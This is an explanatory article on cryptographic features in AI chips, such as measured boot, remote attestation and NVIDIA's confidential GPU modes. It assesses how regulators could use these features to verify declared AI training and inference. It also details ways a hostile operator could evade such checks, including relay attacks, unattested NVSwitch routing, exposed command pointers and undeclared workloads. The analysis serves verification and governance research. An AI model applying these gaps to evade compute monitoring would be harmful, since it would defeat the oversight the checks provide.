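# Cryptographic hardware in AI chips and its use in verifying AI training and inference

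## Keys, hashes and protected processors: the parts of a verifiable chip

Cryptographic hardware in AI chips consists of circuits that hold secret keys, encrypt data, shield programs from the machine's operator and sign statements about the software a chip has loaded. An AI chip is a processor built for machine-learning arithmetic, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). Developers run thousands of them together for training, which computes a model's numerical weights from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce outputs. Chip makers sell the security features mainly to cloud customers who want to keep their data from the company that hosts it. Researchers in AI governance think these features could also let an outsider check what a developer trained or served.

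In such a check, the prover makes a claim about its AI work and the verifier tests the claim. The prover might be a company and the verifier a regulator, or both might be states that have signed an agreement. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification, in general terms, as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. One is security features inside the chip, and the others are network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

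Opinions differ on how far verification can rely on the chip. Some researchers would build on products already on sale, while others want purpose-built chips. A third group relies on mathematical proofs, and a fourth would monitor the data centre from outside. Critics who oppose all mandatory controls would keep them out of chips. The debate centres on a small set of cryptographic tools.

### The cryptographic terms

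A **hash** is a short string of fixed length that a public function computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore hand over the hash of a model's weights now, and if it reveals the weights later, the recipient can check that they are the same ones. If the file is short or easy to guess, the developer must mix in a random value before hashing, or anyone could hash likely candidates and compare. Hash functions can become insecure over time. The older SHA-1 is vulnerable to collision attacks, in which an attacker constructs two inputs with the same hash, so *RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), an Internet Engineering Task Force document on checking network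 equipment remotely, recommends hardware that supports SHA-256.

A **Merkle tree** extends the idea to a large collection. The developer hashes the items, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one root hash remains. Anyone who holds the root can later use the neighbouring hashes along an item's path to confirm that the item belonged to the collection. For a million items, this takes about 20 hashes. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes an audit of this kind, in which the auditor picks a packet of data-centre traffic at random and the prover shows that its earlier commitments included that packet.

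A **digital signature** is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The check is of little use unless the verifier knows whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular device or organisation. In a **certificate chain**, the key in each certificate verifies the signature on the next, starting from a root key that the verifier already accepts. For chips, that root key usually belongs to the manufacturer.

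**Authenticated encryption** scrambles data to keep it private and adds a tag, computed with the secret key, that lets the recipient detect any alteration. A **nonce** is a number used once. In the exchanges below, the verifier picks a new random nonce each time so that an old answer cannot pass for a new one.

### Circuits and keys

Software can do all this arithmetic, but slowly, and it leaves its keys in memory, where the machine's operator may read them. Chips therefore have dedicated circuits for it. An AES engine encrypts and decrypts with the Advanced Encryption Standard, the dominant cipher, fast enough to work on data moving between a processor and its memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes memory encryption in which data leave the processor encrypted and the engine decrypts them only when a computation needs them.

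Keys and nonces have to be unpredictable, so chips also include a random number generator that draws on physical noise. In the IBM 4758, an early security processor, this let each device generate its own initial secret, so an attacker who broke into a few devices learned nothing about the rest (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001, *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*). The mandatory statistical tests on the random numbers added more than 20 seconds to the start-up time.

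A chip also needs a unique secret key to identify it. Manufacturers commonly fuse this key into the silicon, where software cannot rewrite it. The fused key certifies one or more attestation keys, which sign the chip's reports. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues compare two ways of putting the secret key in place in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general architecture for remote attestation. The factory can generate the key outside the chip and copy it in, but must then protect the copy at every step. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key internally and release only the public half. This makes the key easier to keep secret, but the factory must still make sure that it certifies the chip's public key and not one that an attacker has substituted. Either way, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. The component and key that every other claim depends on are called the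 root of trust, and no measurement by the chip can verify them.

### From sealed cards to confidential virtual machines

The oldest problem in this field is how to run a program on a machine that belongs to an adversary. IBM's Abyss project worked on this in the 1980s to prevent software piracy. That work led to the secure co-processor, a small computer inside a sealed package. Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, describe it as a safe haven where a program runs unobserved even though the adversary physically holds the device. They add that remote participants must be able to confirm that they are dealing with an authentic program on an untampered device, which attestation now lets them do.

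The IBM 4758 was a plug-in card with its own 486 processor, memory, random number generator and encryption circuits. Sensors watched for penetration, extreme temperatures, voltage changes and radiation. If they detected any of these, the hardware erased the card's secrets at once, because software would have responded too late. The card might still run the same application afterwards, but it could no longer authenticate itself. Hardware locks also closed off areas of memory one after another during start-up, and only a reset could reopen them, so an application could not tamper with the code beneath it. Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the card earned the first certificate ever issued at Level 4, the highest level of the US standard FIPS 140-1. The sealed package that protected the card shed heat poorly, and Dyer and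 colleagues note that this limited how fast the components could run.

The trusted platform module (TPM) is a cheaper security processor that sits beside a computer's main processor and records what software the computer started. It has between eight and 24 registers for hashes and a key for signing their contents. Other components must take the measurements and send them to the TPM. A remote party can then learn which operating system a machine loaded, but the operating system can still read the memory of every program on it. A TPM's identity also covers only the TPM, not the device that contains it. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if a thief moves a TPM into a counterfeit device, the counterfeit may become indistinguishable from the real device.

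Trusted execution environments (TEEs) brought isolation into the main processor. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. Arm's TrustZone divides a processor into a normal and a secure "world" and blocks the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory. This protects a phone's keys without a second computer. But there is only one secure world, so an outside developer depends on whoever controls it.

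Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, let an application create its own protected area, or enclave. According to Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained*, SGX aims to provide confidentiality and integrity even when the operating system's kernel and the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, are malicious. NCC Group's *Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX)* quotes Intel's term for this, an "inverse sandbox", because the hardware seals in the legitimate program instead of trying to confine the malware. Early enclaves had little memory, and developers had to write software specially for them.

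Confidential virtual machines removed most of that burden. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so ordinary applications can run inside. The hypervisor still allocates memory and devices, but it can access the machine's contents only in encrypted form. Cloud companies including Google, Microsoft and Tencent offer such machines as part of confidential computing, the protection of data during processing.

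Confidential virtual machines are more convenient than SGX enclaves but have a larger trusted computing base, the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. An SGX enclave could exclude the operating system from this base. A confidential virtual machine includes a kernel, and an attacker who compromises that kernel after launch could alter the programs running on it. Newer designs also focus more on hostile software than on the physical tampering that the 4758's armour guarded against. An AI developer under inspection would have the chips in its own building, which makes physical tampering a threat again. Large models also need GPUs as well as central processors, so the protected area has to cover both.

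### One attestation, step by step

*Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) explains why attestation is needed. A customer who distrusts a host enough to want a TEE cannot rely on the host's word that it has used one, so the evidence has to come from the chip.

Take a server that starts in three stages: firmware, then a bootloader, then an operating system kernel. At power-on a protected register holds a known value, *R*₀. Trusted code in the device hashes the firmware and adds the result to the register before the firmware runs. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, and the bootloader for the kernel. With *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

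*R*₁ = *H*(*R*₀ ‖ *H*(firmware))

*R*₂ = *H*(*R*₁ ‖ *H*(bootloader))

*R*₃ = *H*(*R*₂ ‖ *H*(kernel))

This process is called measured boot. Each hash of a component is a measurement, and the update rule is called "extend". Software can only extend the register's current value, not replace it with a value of its choice. Arthur and Challener point out in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can remove a measurement from the register, because the hash is one-way. The device also keeps an ordinary log of the measurements in order.

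The verifier now sends a nonce. The chip combines the nonce with *R*₃, signs both with its attestation key, and returns this signed "quote" with the log and its certificates. The verifier then makes five checks:

1. The certificates lead to a root key that it accepts, and no issuer has revoked any of them.
2. The signature on the quote matches the certified attestation key.
3. The nonce in the quote is the one it sent.
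4. Extending a fresh register with the measurements in the log reproduces *R*₃.
5. Each measurement in the log equals a reference value, the known hash of an approved component.

An example with small numbers shows the effect of an alteration. Suppose each component's hash is a number below 97, and "extend" means multiplying the old register value by 5, adding the component's hash and taking the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 0, and someone changes the bootloader so that its hash goes from 40 to 41.

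| Stage | Genuine component | Register | Component after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bootloader | 40 | 3 | 41 | 4 |
| Kernel | 71 | 86 | 71 | 91 |

The verifier expects 86 and receives 91. If the operator edited the log to show the old bootloader, the log would give 86 but the signed quote would still contain 91. Sending an old quote from before the change would also fail, because it would contain the wrong nonce. The altered bootloader cannot erase its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran. It could misreport the kernel, and under this toy rule a false measurement of 66 would bring the register back to 86. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives the register a chosen value.

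In practice, there may be no single correct *R*₃, because the final value depends on the order in which parts are loaded, and operating systems often vary that order from one start to the next. Fedorkow and colleagues explain that the verifier then uses the register to confirm that the log is genuine and judges the log's entries one by one.

Measured boot records an unapproved component but still runs it. Secure boot, a companion feature, blocks system software that lacks an approved signature. Baker and colleagues treat secure boot as a prerequisite for verification by AI chips because it could force every chip to run software that keeps the required records, provided that nobody can disable it without leaving a trace.

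Even when all five checks succeed, a valid quote shows only which software a particular device had loaded. A fresh nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may date from a start-up weeks earlier. If an attacker has taken over the kernel since then, *R*₃ will not have changed. A match with the reference values also doesn't show that the approved software is trustworthy. Someone still has to read the code and confirm that the published code produces the program whose hash the chip reported.

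### Accurate, compliant and complete

A TEE can extend this pattern from start-up software to the AI work itself. The goal is assurance that a given output came from running a given program on a given input, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls computational integrity. Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical approach to the same goal. In Bursell's sketch of how such assurances could be linked, a TEE signs a certificate for the data and code used in training, the developer embeds that certificate in the inference system, and a second certificate covers the system while it runs. A user could then trace an answer back to the training data.

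To check compliance with an AI rule, a verifier starts with workload declarations. These are the developer's records of each computation, and they give the model, data, output and resources, often as hashes. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into parts that amount to three requirements, which Gloria Z also uses: the declarations must be accurate, the declared work must comply with the rule, and the declarations must be complete, with no workloads left out.

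A rule might limit training to fewer than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and ban some kinds of biological sequence data. Under this rule, a developer declares that it produced weights with a certain hash by running certain code on a certain dataset, and that it stayed under the limit. The declaration is accurate if this code and dataset did produce these weights. But a developer could honestly declare a dataset that contains banned sequences, so the verifier also has to test the data for them, preferably inside a TEE that reveals only the result. Even if the declaration is accurate and the declared training complies with the rule, the developer may train the same weights further on other chips without reporting it.

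For inference, Gloria Z gives the example of a company which declares that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs only runs a particular set of models. Each entry in its log records that a server ran model *M* on data *X* at a certain time and produced output *Y*, with hashes in place of the contents. The log is inaccurate if another model produced *Y*, or if the company overstates how much computing a job required, which would free chip time for something else. Compliance may require that *M* is an approved model and that every request went through a safety filter. Completeness puts an upper limit on the computing that the log doesn't account for.

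The requirements call for different evidence. A power meter can help check completeness, because undeclared work uses electricity. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) has to assume that the declared computation really ran, and leaves the proof of that to other methods, such as running the work again. A signed certificate from a chip can be strong evidence about the job it covers, but it can't show whether other jobs ran without one. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a prover who intends to cheat will pick the requirement where it is least likely to be caught.

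Completeness is the hardest of the three for a chip to support. It covers both undeclared work on known machines and entire undeclared clusters, which send no attestations. Even on a known machine, an attestation from one confidential virtual machine covers only that virtual machine, and the hypervisor could start a second one with a different model and no monitoring. Gloria Z calculates that just 1% of the 10,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days, if each GPU performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (10¹⁷ for the 1% combined). That total is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

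## How an NVIDIA data-centre GPU proves its identity and state

A confidential virtual machine protects a program while it runs on a server's central processor (CPU), but most of the arithmetic in AI training and inference happens on GPUs. NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first GPU sold with this kind of protection. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, a list of its posts on the subject, early users got the feature in July 2023 and general access followed in April 2024. The Blackwell and Rubin generations have since extended the protection from one GPU to a whole rack.

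NVIDIA publishes overviews of the design and some of its driver code, but most of the firmware is closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University therefore studied the H100 from the outside. They added logging code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by the closed software and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could watch the traffic between the CPU and the GPU but not the inside of the chip, so they had to infer parts of their account.

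### Why the GPU needs a protected CPU beside it

A GPU program starts on the CPU, where NVIDIA's driver software configures the GPU, copies the model and data to it and sends it commands. Whoever controls the driver could read the data before it reaches the GPU, or give the GPU different work. The H100's confidential mode therefore requires the driver to run inside a confidential virtual machine (Intel TDX or AMD SEV). Gu and colleagues count this virtual machine as a critical part of the trusted computing base, because an attacker who takes it over also defeats the GPU's protection.

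The connection between the CPU and GPU is another weak point. Data travel over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link for plug-in devices, and commonly used bus analysers can record everything on it. The GPU also cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, which is closed to all devices. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes the workaround. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and places them in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that the GPU may read. The GPU copies the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into its own protected memory. Results return the same way.

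The cipher is AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, with 256-bit keys. It also needs a different value for each message, which the sender and receiver derive from their own message counts. If an attacker records a message and resends it later, the check fails because the receiver's count has moved on. Passing data through the bounce buffer adds time, mainly in jobs that move a lot of data for each unit of arithmetic.

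NVIDIA designed these measures to protect against an operator who controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, taps the PCIe link or tries to install old firmware. The white paper excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats covered. As an example of such a physical attack, Gu and colleagues describe opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which they consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

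### Security engines and a signed start-up

The H100 has several small processors and data movers that enforce confidential mode. NVIDIA added some for the purpose and adapted others.

| Engine | Role in confidential mode | Session keys |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks the signature on the GSP's firmware | None listed |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU's resources and negotiates keys with the driver | 6 |
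| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks and decrypts commands, wipes freed memory, and probably produces the attestation report | 6 |
| Copy engines | Move bulk data, and encrypt whatever leaves protected memory | 32 |

Secure boot starts these engines in order. On some boards the sequence begins with a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736. Both this chip and permanent code inside the FSP check the signature on the FSP's firmware. The FSP then starts the GSP, whose firmware comes with NVIDIA's driver and sits in unprotected system memory. The GSP's firmware has two parts, a small first stage and a much larger resource manager. The driver sends the FSP the address of the first stage, along with its hashes, public keys and signature. The FSP copies the first stage, verifies the signature and lets it run. The first stage then copies the resource manager into GPU memory, verifies it and starts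 it.

The driver can deliver this firmware but cannot change it, because the GPU runs only code that NVIDIA has signed. For the same reason, a regulator or other verifier that wanted the firmware to keep extra records of the GPU's work would need NVIDIA to sign the new code.

Accounts differ on which engine handles attestation. According to a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's GTC conference, it is the FSP, but NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is right, but argue that it makes no difference to security because both engines are inside the trusted boundary. They suspect that NVIDIA is moving functions from one to the other. In the driver code for Blackwell, SEC2 can also start the GSP, a task the FSP performs on Hopper.

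### The session and its keys

The driver and the GPU next need secret keys that the operator cannot learn, even though their messages cross a link that the operator can tap. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating hardware components and setting up encrypted sessions. Its key step is a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the basic version, both sides know a number *g* and a large prime *p*. The driver picks a secret *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*. The GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at the same number:

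(*g*ᵇ)ᵃ mod *p* = (*g*ᵃ)ᵇ mod *p*

An eavesdropper who sees both messages has no practical way to compute this shared number. But an operator could intercept the messages and run a separate exchange with each side, so the driver also has to authenticate the GPU.

The shared number becomes a master secret from which the driver and the GPU derive all other keys. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on an H100, of which 32 belong to the eight copy engines. Each engine has four keys because traffic to and from the GPU uses different keys, as do ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel. The GPU destroys the keys when it resets.

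Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of data transfer and found that NVIDIA had left some control information exposed by adapting older software piece by piece. For example, the contents of messages between the driver and the GSP are encrypted, but the pointers that mark which message to read next are in plaintext in memory that the host can change. A hostile operator might edit the pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so the signals it sends when it finishes a task, such as wiping memory, are also unprotected.

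In a verification scheme, the hostile operator could be the AI developer itself, and dropped or repeated commands could make the actual computation differ from the declared one. Gu and colleagues describe a partial loss of integrity and reported their findings to NVIDIA, but they did not demonstrate such an attack on a real training run. They could not assess the most important path, which carries model weights and programs, because the software that controls it is closed-source.

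### Protected memory and the register firewall

In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes a "compute protected region". The idea came from an older NVIDIA feature that stopped software from copying decoded films out of GPU memory. Data in the region are in plaintext, which lets the arithmetic units work at full speed, and hardware rules keep the data from leaking. Once a compute engine has accessed the region, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. The copy engines can write outside the region, but they encrypt the data first. The CPU cannot read the region.

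The GPU also has control registers, small storage cells that hold its settings and status. On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change them through a range of addresses called BAR0. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues measured the effect with a program that simulated an attacker on the host. It read the entire 16-megabyte range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, first in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode.

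| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The remaining 0.02% comes to 1,042 fields. NVIDIA leaves some registers open because the host still has to manage the GPU, but it has not published what all of them do. Gu and colleagues call on NVIDIA to explain them. Their scan shows how much the firewall hides, but a zero could mean either that a register is blocked or that the address is unused. The program only read registers, so the scan did not test whether an attacker could write to them.

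Confidential mode also restricts access to the chip by disabling the JTAG port, which engineers use for debugging, and limiting the server's remote-maintenance controller to basic information about the card's health.

### From the fused key to the signed report

NVIDIA fuses a unique Device Identity Key into each chip, and this key certifies the attestation key that signs attestation reports. The GPU derives the attestation key by mixing a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware would produce a different attestation key.

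The verifier, here a program inside the confidential virtual machine, first collects five certificates:

1. The attestation certificate contains the public key that checks the report. The GPU's device key signs this certificate.
2. The device identity certificate identifies the individual GPU. NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs it.
3. The provisioner certificate belongs to that authority.
4. The model certificate links the provisioner to the root.
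5. The root certificate belongs to NVIDIA and carries its own signature.

The first two certificates come from the GPU and the others from the driver. Since a compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, the verifier discards the driver's copy and uses its own. It then checks the signatures along the chain and queries an online NVIDIA service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Revocation lets NVIDIA withdraw its endorsement from a GPU whose key has leaked, even though the key in the silicon cannot change.

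If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the attestation report. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. Hashing the GPU's entire memory and every register would be impractical, so NVIDIA measures only the parts that matter most for security. The report also lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.

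The verifier uses these version numbers to download the matching reference values from NVIDIA. The values come in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, each with its own certificate chain. The verifier compares every measurement in the report with the permitted values. If any measurement does not match, the GPU fails verification. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, which it must be in to run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform.

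Software in the customer's virtual machine controls the ready switch. NVIDIA built the procedure to protect a customer from a cloud provider, and an outside inspector cannot veto it. The inspector also depends on NVIDIA for the root key, the revocation service and the reference values. This could be a problem if the parties do not trust NVIDIA.

### What the report leaves out

A valid report confirms that the device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode with known firmware and a known driver. It does not identify the model in the GPU's memory, the data being processed or the purpose of the job. If a company declares that a server only runs an approved chatbot, but then loads different weights or starts a training run, the GPU's report can stay the same because none of the measured components has changed.

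The CPU's attestation can fill part of this gap. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the CPU measures the machine's initial contents, which can include the program that will train or run the model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a remote service that checks the GPU's report and the CPU's measurements together. If both pass, the owner can send the virtual machine secrets such as the model's decryption key. NVIDIA describes a similar arrangement for containerised applications, in which a key broker withholds the decryption key until attestation succeeds.

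An inspector could also use the combined evidence from the CPU and GPU to check which model and data a job used. The developer and the inspector would first agree on the software for the virtual machine. This software would hash the model's weights before loading them, block any model that was not on an approved list, and sign a record of each job. The CPU's attestation would show that the agreed software had started, and the software's records would identify the model and data. The GPU's report would show that the work went to a genuine GPU in a known state. But the software would have to prevent anyone from bypassing its checks. If it let an administrator log in and start another program, the start-up measurements would still match.

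The release of decryption keys is less useful to an inspector because it protects a model's owner from the company that hosts the model. A developer under inspection is usually the owner and can give the key to any machine.

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests. An inspector could ask for fresh GPU reports during a months-long training run. These reports would reveal a change in firmware or mode, but not in training data.

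In full confidential mode, NVIDIA also disables the GPU's performance counters, which record how programs use the hardware, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. A separate development mode keeps them on. Without the counters, an inspector would probably have to estimate how many FLOP a job used from the agreed software's records or from measurements taken outside the chip.

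The CPU and GPU reports must also come from the same machine. In a relay attack, an operator forwards the inspector's nonce to a compliant GPU elsewhere and passes off its response as the local GPU's. An unmodified driver makes this harder because it encrypts its commands with keys shared only with the GPU it has authenticated. The inspector must therefore check the virtual machine's software, including the driver, before relying on the GPU's report. In the outline of a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) still listed binding separate components into one trusted system among the field's open problems.

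### From one GPU to several

Gu and colleagues tested the simplest mode, in which one virtual machine receives one whole H100. According to later release notes, NVIDIA also supports several such virtual machines on the same server. The notes also list the H20 and H800, Hopper versions made for the Chinese market, so the feature is not limited to chips for the US and its allies.

Large models need several GPUs at once. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection, and NVSwitch chips route the traffic. Each hardware generation has handled this connection differently.

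| Mode | Size of the protected environment | NVLink traffic | Scope of attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 GPU | Not used | GPU and virtual machine |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted | GPUs, switches and virtual machine |
| Blackwell, multiple GPUs | Up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted | GPUs and virtual machine, but on B300 not the switches' routing |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted | Whole rack intended; binding its parts together remains difficult |

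NVIDIA released Protected PCIe in April 2025 for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs. One virtual machine controls all eight GPUs and the four switches between them, and the attestation covers both. Data are encrypted on PCIe but not on NVLink, because NVIDIA wanted to avoid slowing it down. No other customer shares the switches, so leaving NVLink unencrypted is reasonable for many cloud users. But Gu and colleagues point out that someone who can intercept traffic at the switches or on the links may be able to read or alter it. A developer that owns the server would have the physical access to attempt this.

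Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, and one virtual machine can use up to eight B200s or B300s. The configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* for another Blackwell product, the RTX Pro 6000, does not support the features that divide one GPU among several users. This helps a little with completeness, because the operator cannot use part of such a GPU for a second, undeclared job while it belongs to an attested virtual machine.

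NVIDIA also plans to replace the bounce buffer with direct access. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine give a device access to its private memory after checking the device's identity and firmware. A companion standard specifies how hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Direct access requires support from the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell still used bounce buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption in February 2026.

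### Whether Blackwell encrypts its memory

Descriptions of Blackwell differ on whether the GPU encrypts its own memory or only blocks access to it. The H100's high-bandwidth memory holds plaintext, and NVIDIA relies on the firewall to keep software out and on the memory's position inside the chip package to prevent physical probing.

NVIDIA's white paper, updated for Blackwell in August 2025, describes encryption of all data that enter or leave the GPU. Neither the white paper nor NVIDIA's product page says that Blackwell encrypts its high-bandwidth memory, though loose wording in both may give that impression. The white paper mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but that sentence is in a passage about hostile hypervisors and does not describe encrypting data at rest in GPU memory. The product page refers to encrypting data "during execution".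 Blackwell probably encrypts the links and firewalls the memory, as Hopper does, although NVIDIA has not said so outright.

Yin and Wang (2026), of the confidential-computing company Phala, reach the same conclusion in *The Serialized Bridge*. They cite Gu and colleagues and add speed tests on a B300. In confidential mode, a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications took only 0.12% longer, and a memory-bandwidth test ran at 91% of its normal speed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gu and colleagues studied the H100, not the B300, and a dedicated encryption circuit might slow memory very little.

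If the memory is in plaintext, anyone able to probe inside the package could read the model's weights. The RTX Pro 6000 may be easier to attack this way because its GDDR7 memory chips are mounted on the board instead of inside the GPU's package.

### The unattested switch fabric

On a B300 server, eight GPUs share two NVSwitch chips, and the server's owner can divide the GPUs among several customers in groups, or partitions, of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang found 15 possible partitions on their machine: one of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. They ran two confidential virtual machines at the same time with two GPUs each, and each detected only its own pair. Data moved between the two GPUs in a pair at 510 gigabytes per second.

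Yin and Wang know of no earlier public tests of the mode, but these tests are incomplete. The researchers had limited time with the hardware. They started a four-GPU partition but did not run any workloads on it, and a software bug stopped them from testing all eight GPUs together.

Before the customer's virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, which runs on the host, programs the switches so that each partition's traffic reaches the right GPUs. Under Protected PCIe, one virtual machine receives all the GPUs and switches, so its attestation can include the switches. Customers who share the switches on a B300 cannot each control them, so the host still programs them. But the host is outside every customer's protected environment, and the customer's evidence contains no measurement of the host's software.

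A customer on the B300 could therefore check the attestation of its own virtual machine, the reports from its GPUs and the state of the NVLink connections as seen from inside the virtual machine. It could not check which version of Fabric Manager had set up the partition, how the host had configured it, or which routes the switches were using.

NVLink encryption should limit the harm to a customer's privacy, because a GPU that received misrouted data would not have the key to read it. The missing information also matters to an inspector, because the routing tables determine which GPUs can exchange data over the switches, and a rule limiting the size of training clusters might depend on this. As long as the host controls the tables and nothing attests them, the inspector has to rely on the operator's account or find out some other way. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a separate,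 attested virtual machine and signing the routing information.

### Whole racks and bare-metal servers

NVIDIA lists the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, as in full production. NVIDIA describes the GPUs, CPUs and interconnects as a single security domain, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative credits this to the Vera CPU's confidential-computing feature. Customers usually pair Hopper and Blackwell GPUs with an Intel or AMD CPU. NVIDIA makes both chips in this rack, which could simplify attestation but also means that the inspector depends more on one company.

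Nertney and Gilson describe attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single trusted system as a separate challenge. An inspector would need to know that all the reports came from the same rack and that none was missing. NVIDIA includes the interconnects in the security domain, but this does not establish that a customer can attest the switches' routing, which Yin and Wang found to be a gap on the B300.

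NVIDIA now also lets a confidential GPU run without a confidential virtual machine. In October 2026 it introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which gives a model's owner direct control of a dedicated server without a hypervisor. A Chinese news report, 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), lists hardware isolation, cryptographic attestation and access control as the protections in Confidential Bare Metal. It also reports that NVIDIA's confidential computing now supports the Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and two eight-GPU Rubin systems.

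NVIDIA sells this product to AI companies that want to run their models in other people's data centres. It might also help with completeness, because no hypervisor underneath could start an undeclared virtual machine. An attestation covering all of the server's system software would make work harder to hide. But the model's owner manages that software, so an inspector would still have to agree with the owner on what it could run.

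### Accelerators from other makers

AMD and Intel make the CPUs in most confidential GPU systems. Both are adding support for trusted devices to access a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, which AMD calls SEV-TIO and Intel calls TDX Connect. Both features rely on industry standards, including SPDM and TDISP, so a company other than NVIDIA could build an accelerator that attests itself to the same virtual machines.

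Google Cloud rents out NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and, according to Sina (新浪网), is extending this to servers with the GB300 NVL72. Google's Private AI Compute service, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, in a protected environment that users' devices can check by remote attestation. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service on Apple chips, and NVIDIA says NVIDIA GPUs will help expand the service.

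Gu and colleagues also cite work on protected environments for other AI chips, including neural processing units and Graphcore's IPUs. They note that designers of these chips have generally had more freedom to change the hardware than researchers working with commercial GPUs. For example, Graviton, a 2018 proposal for a confidential GPU, required changes to the GPU's command processor, and its designers could test it only by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was closed to them.

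## The case for building on confidential computing already sold

Some AI companies already sell services that let customers check which software handles their data. Gloria Z, in an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI governance could reuse the technology behind these services. Governments probably can't force AI companies to build new auditing systems quickly, so it would be easier to start with technology that companies already build and maintain for profit.

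When a customer opens a session with a confidential computing service, the customer's app verifies the server's attestation before sending any data. The argument is that an auditor could run the same check on the same server without seeing anyone's data. The company would add rules to the server software, such as applying a safety filter and keeping a log, and the auditor would confirm that the attested software contains them. The auditor need not work for a government, and outsiders could use the same method to check that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance.

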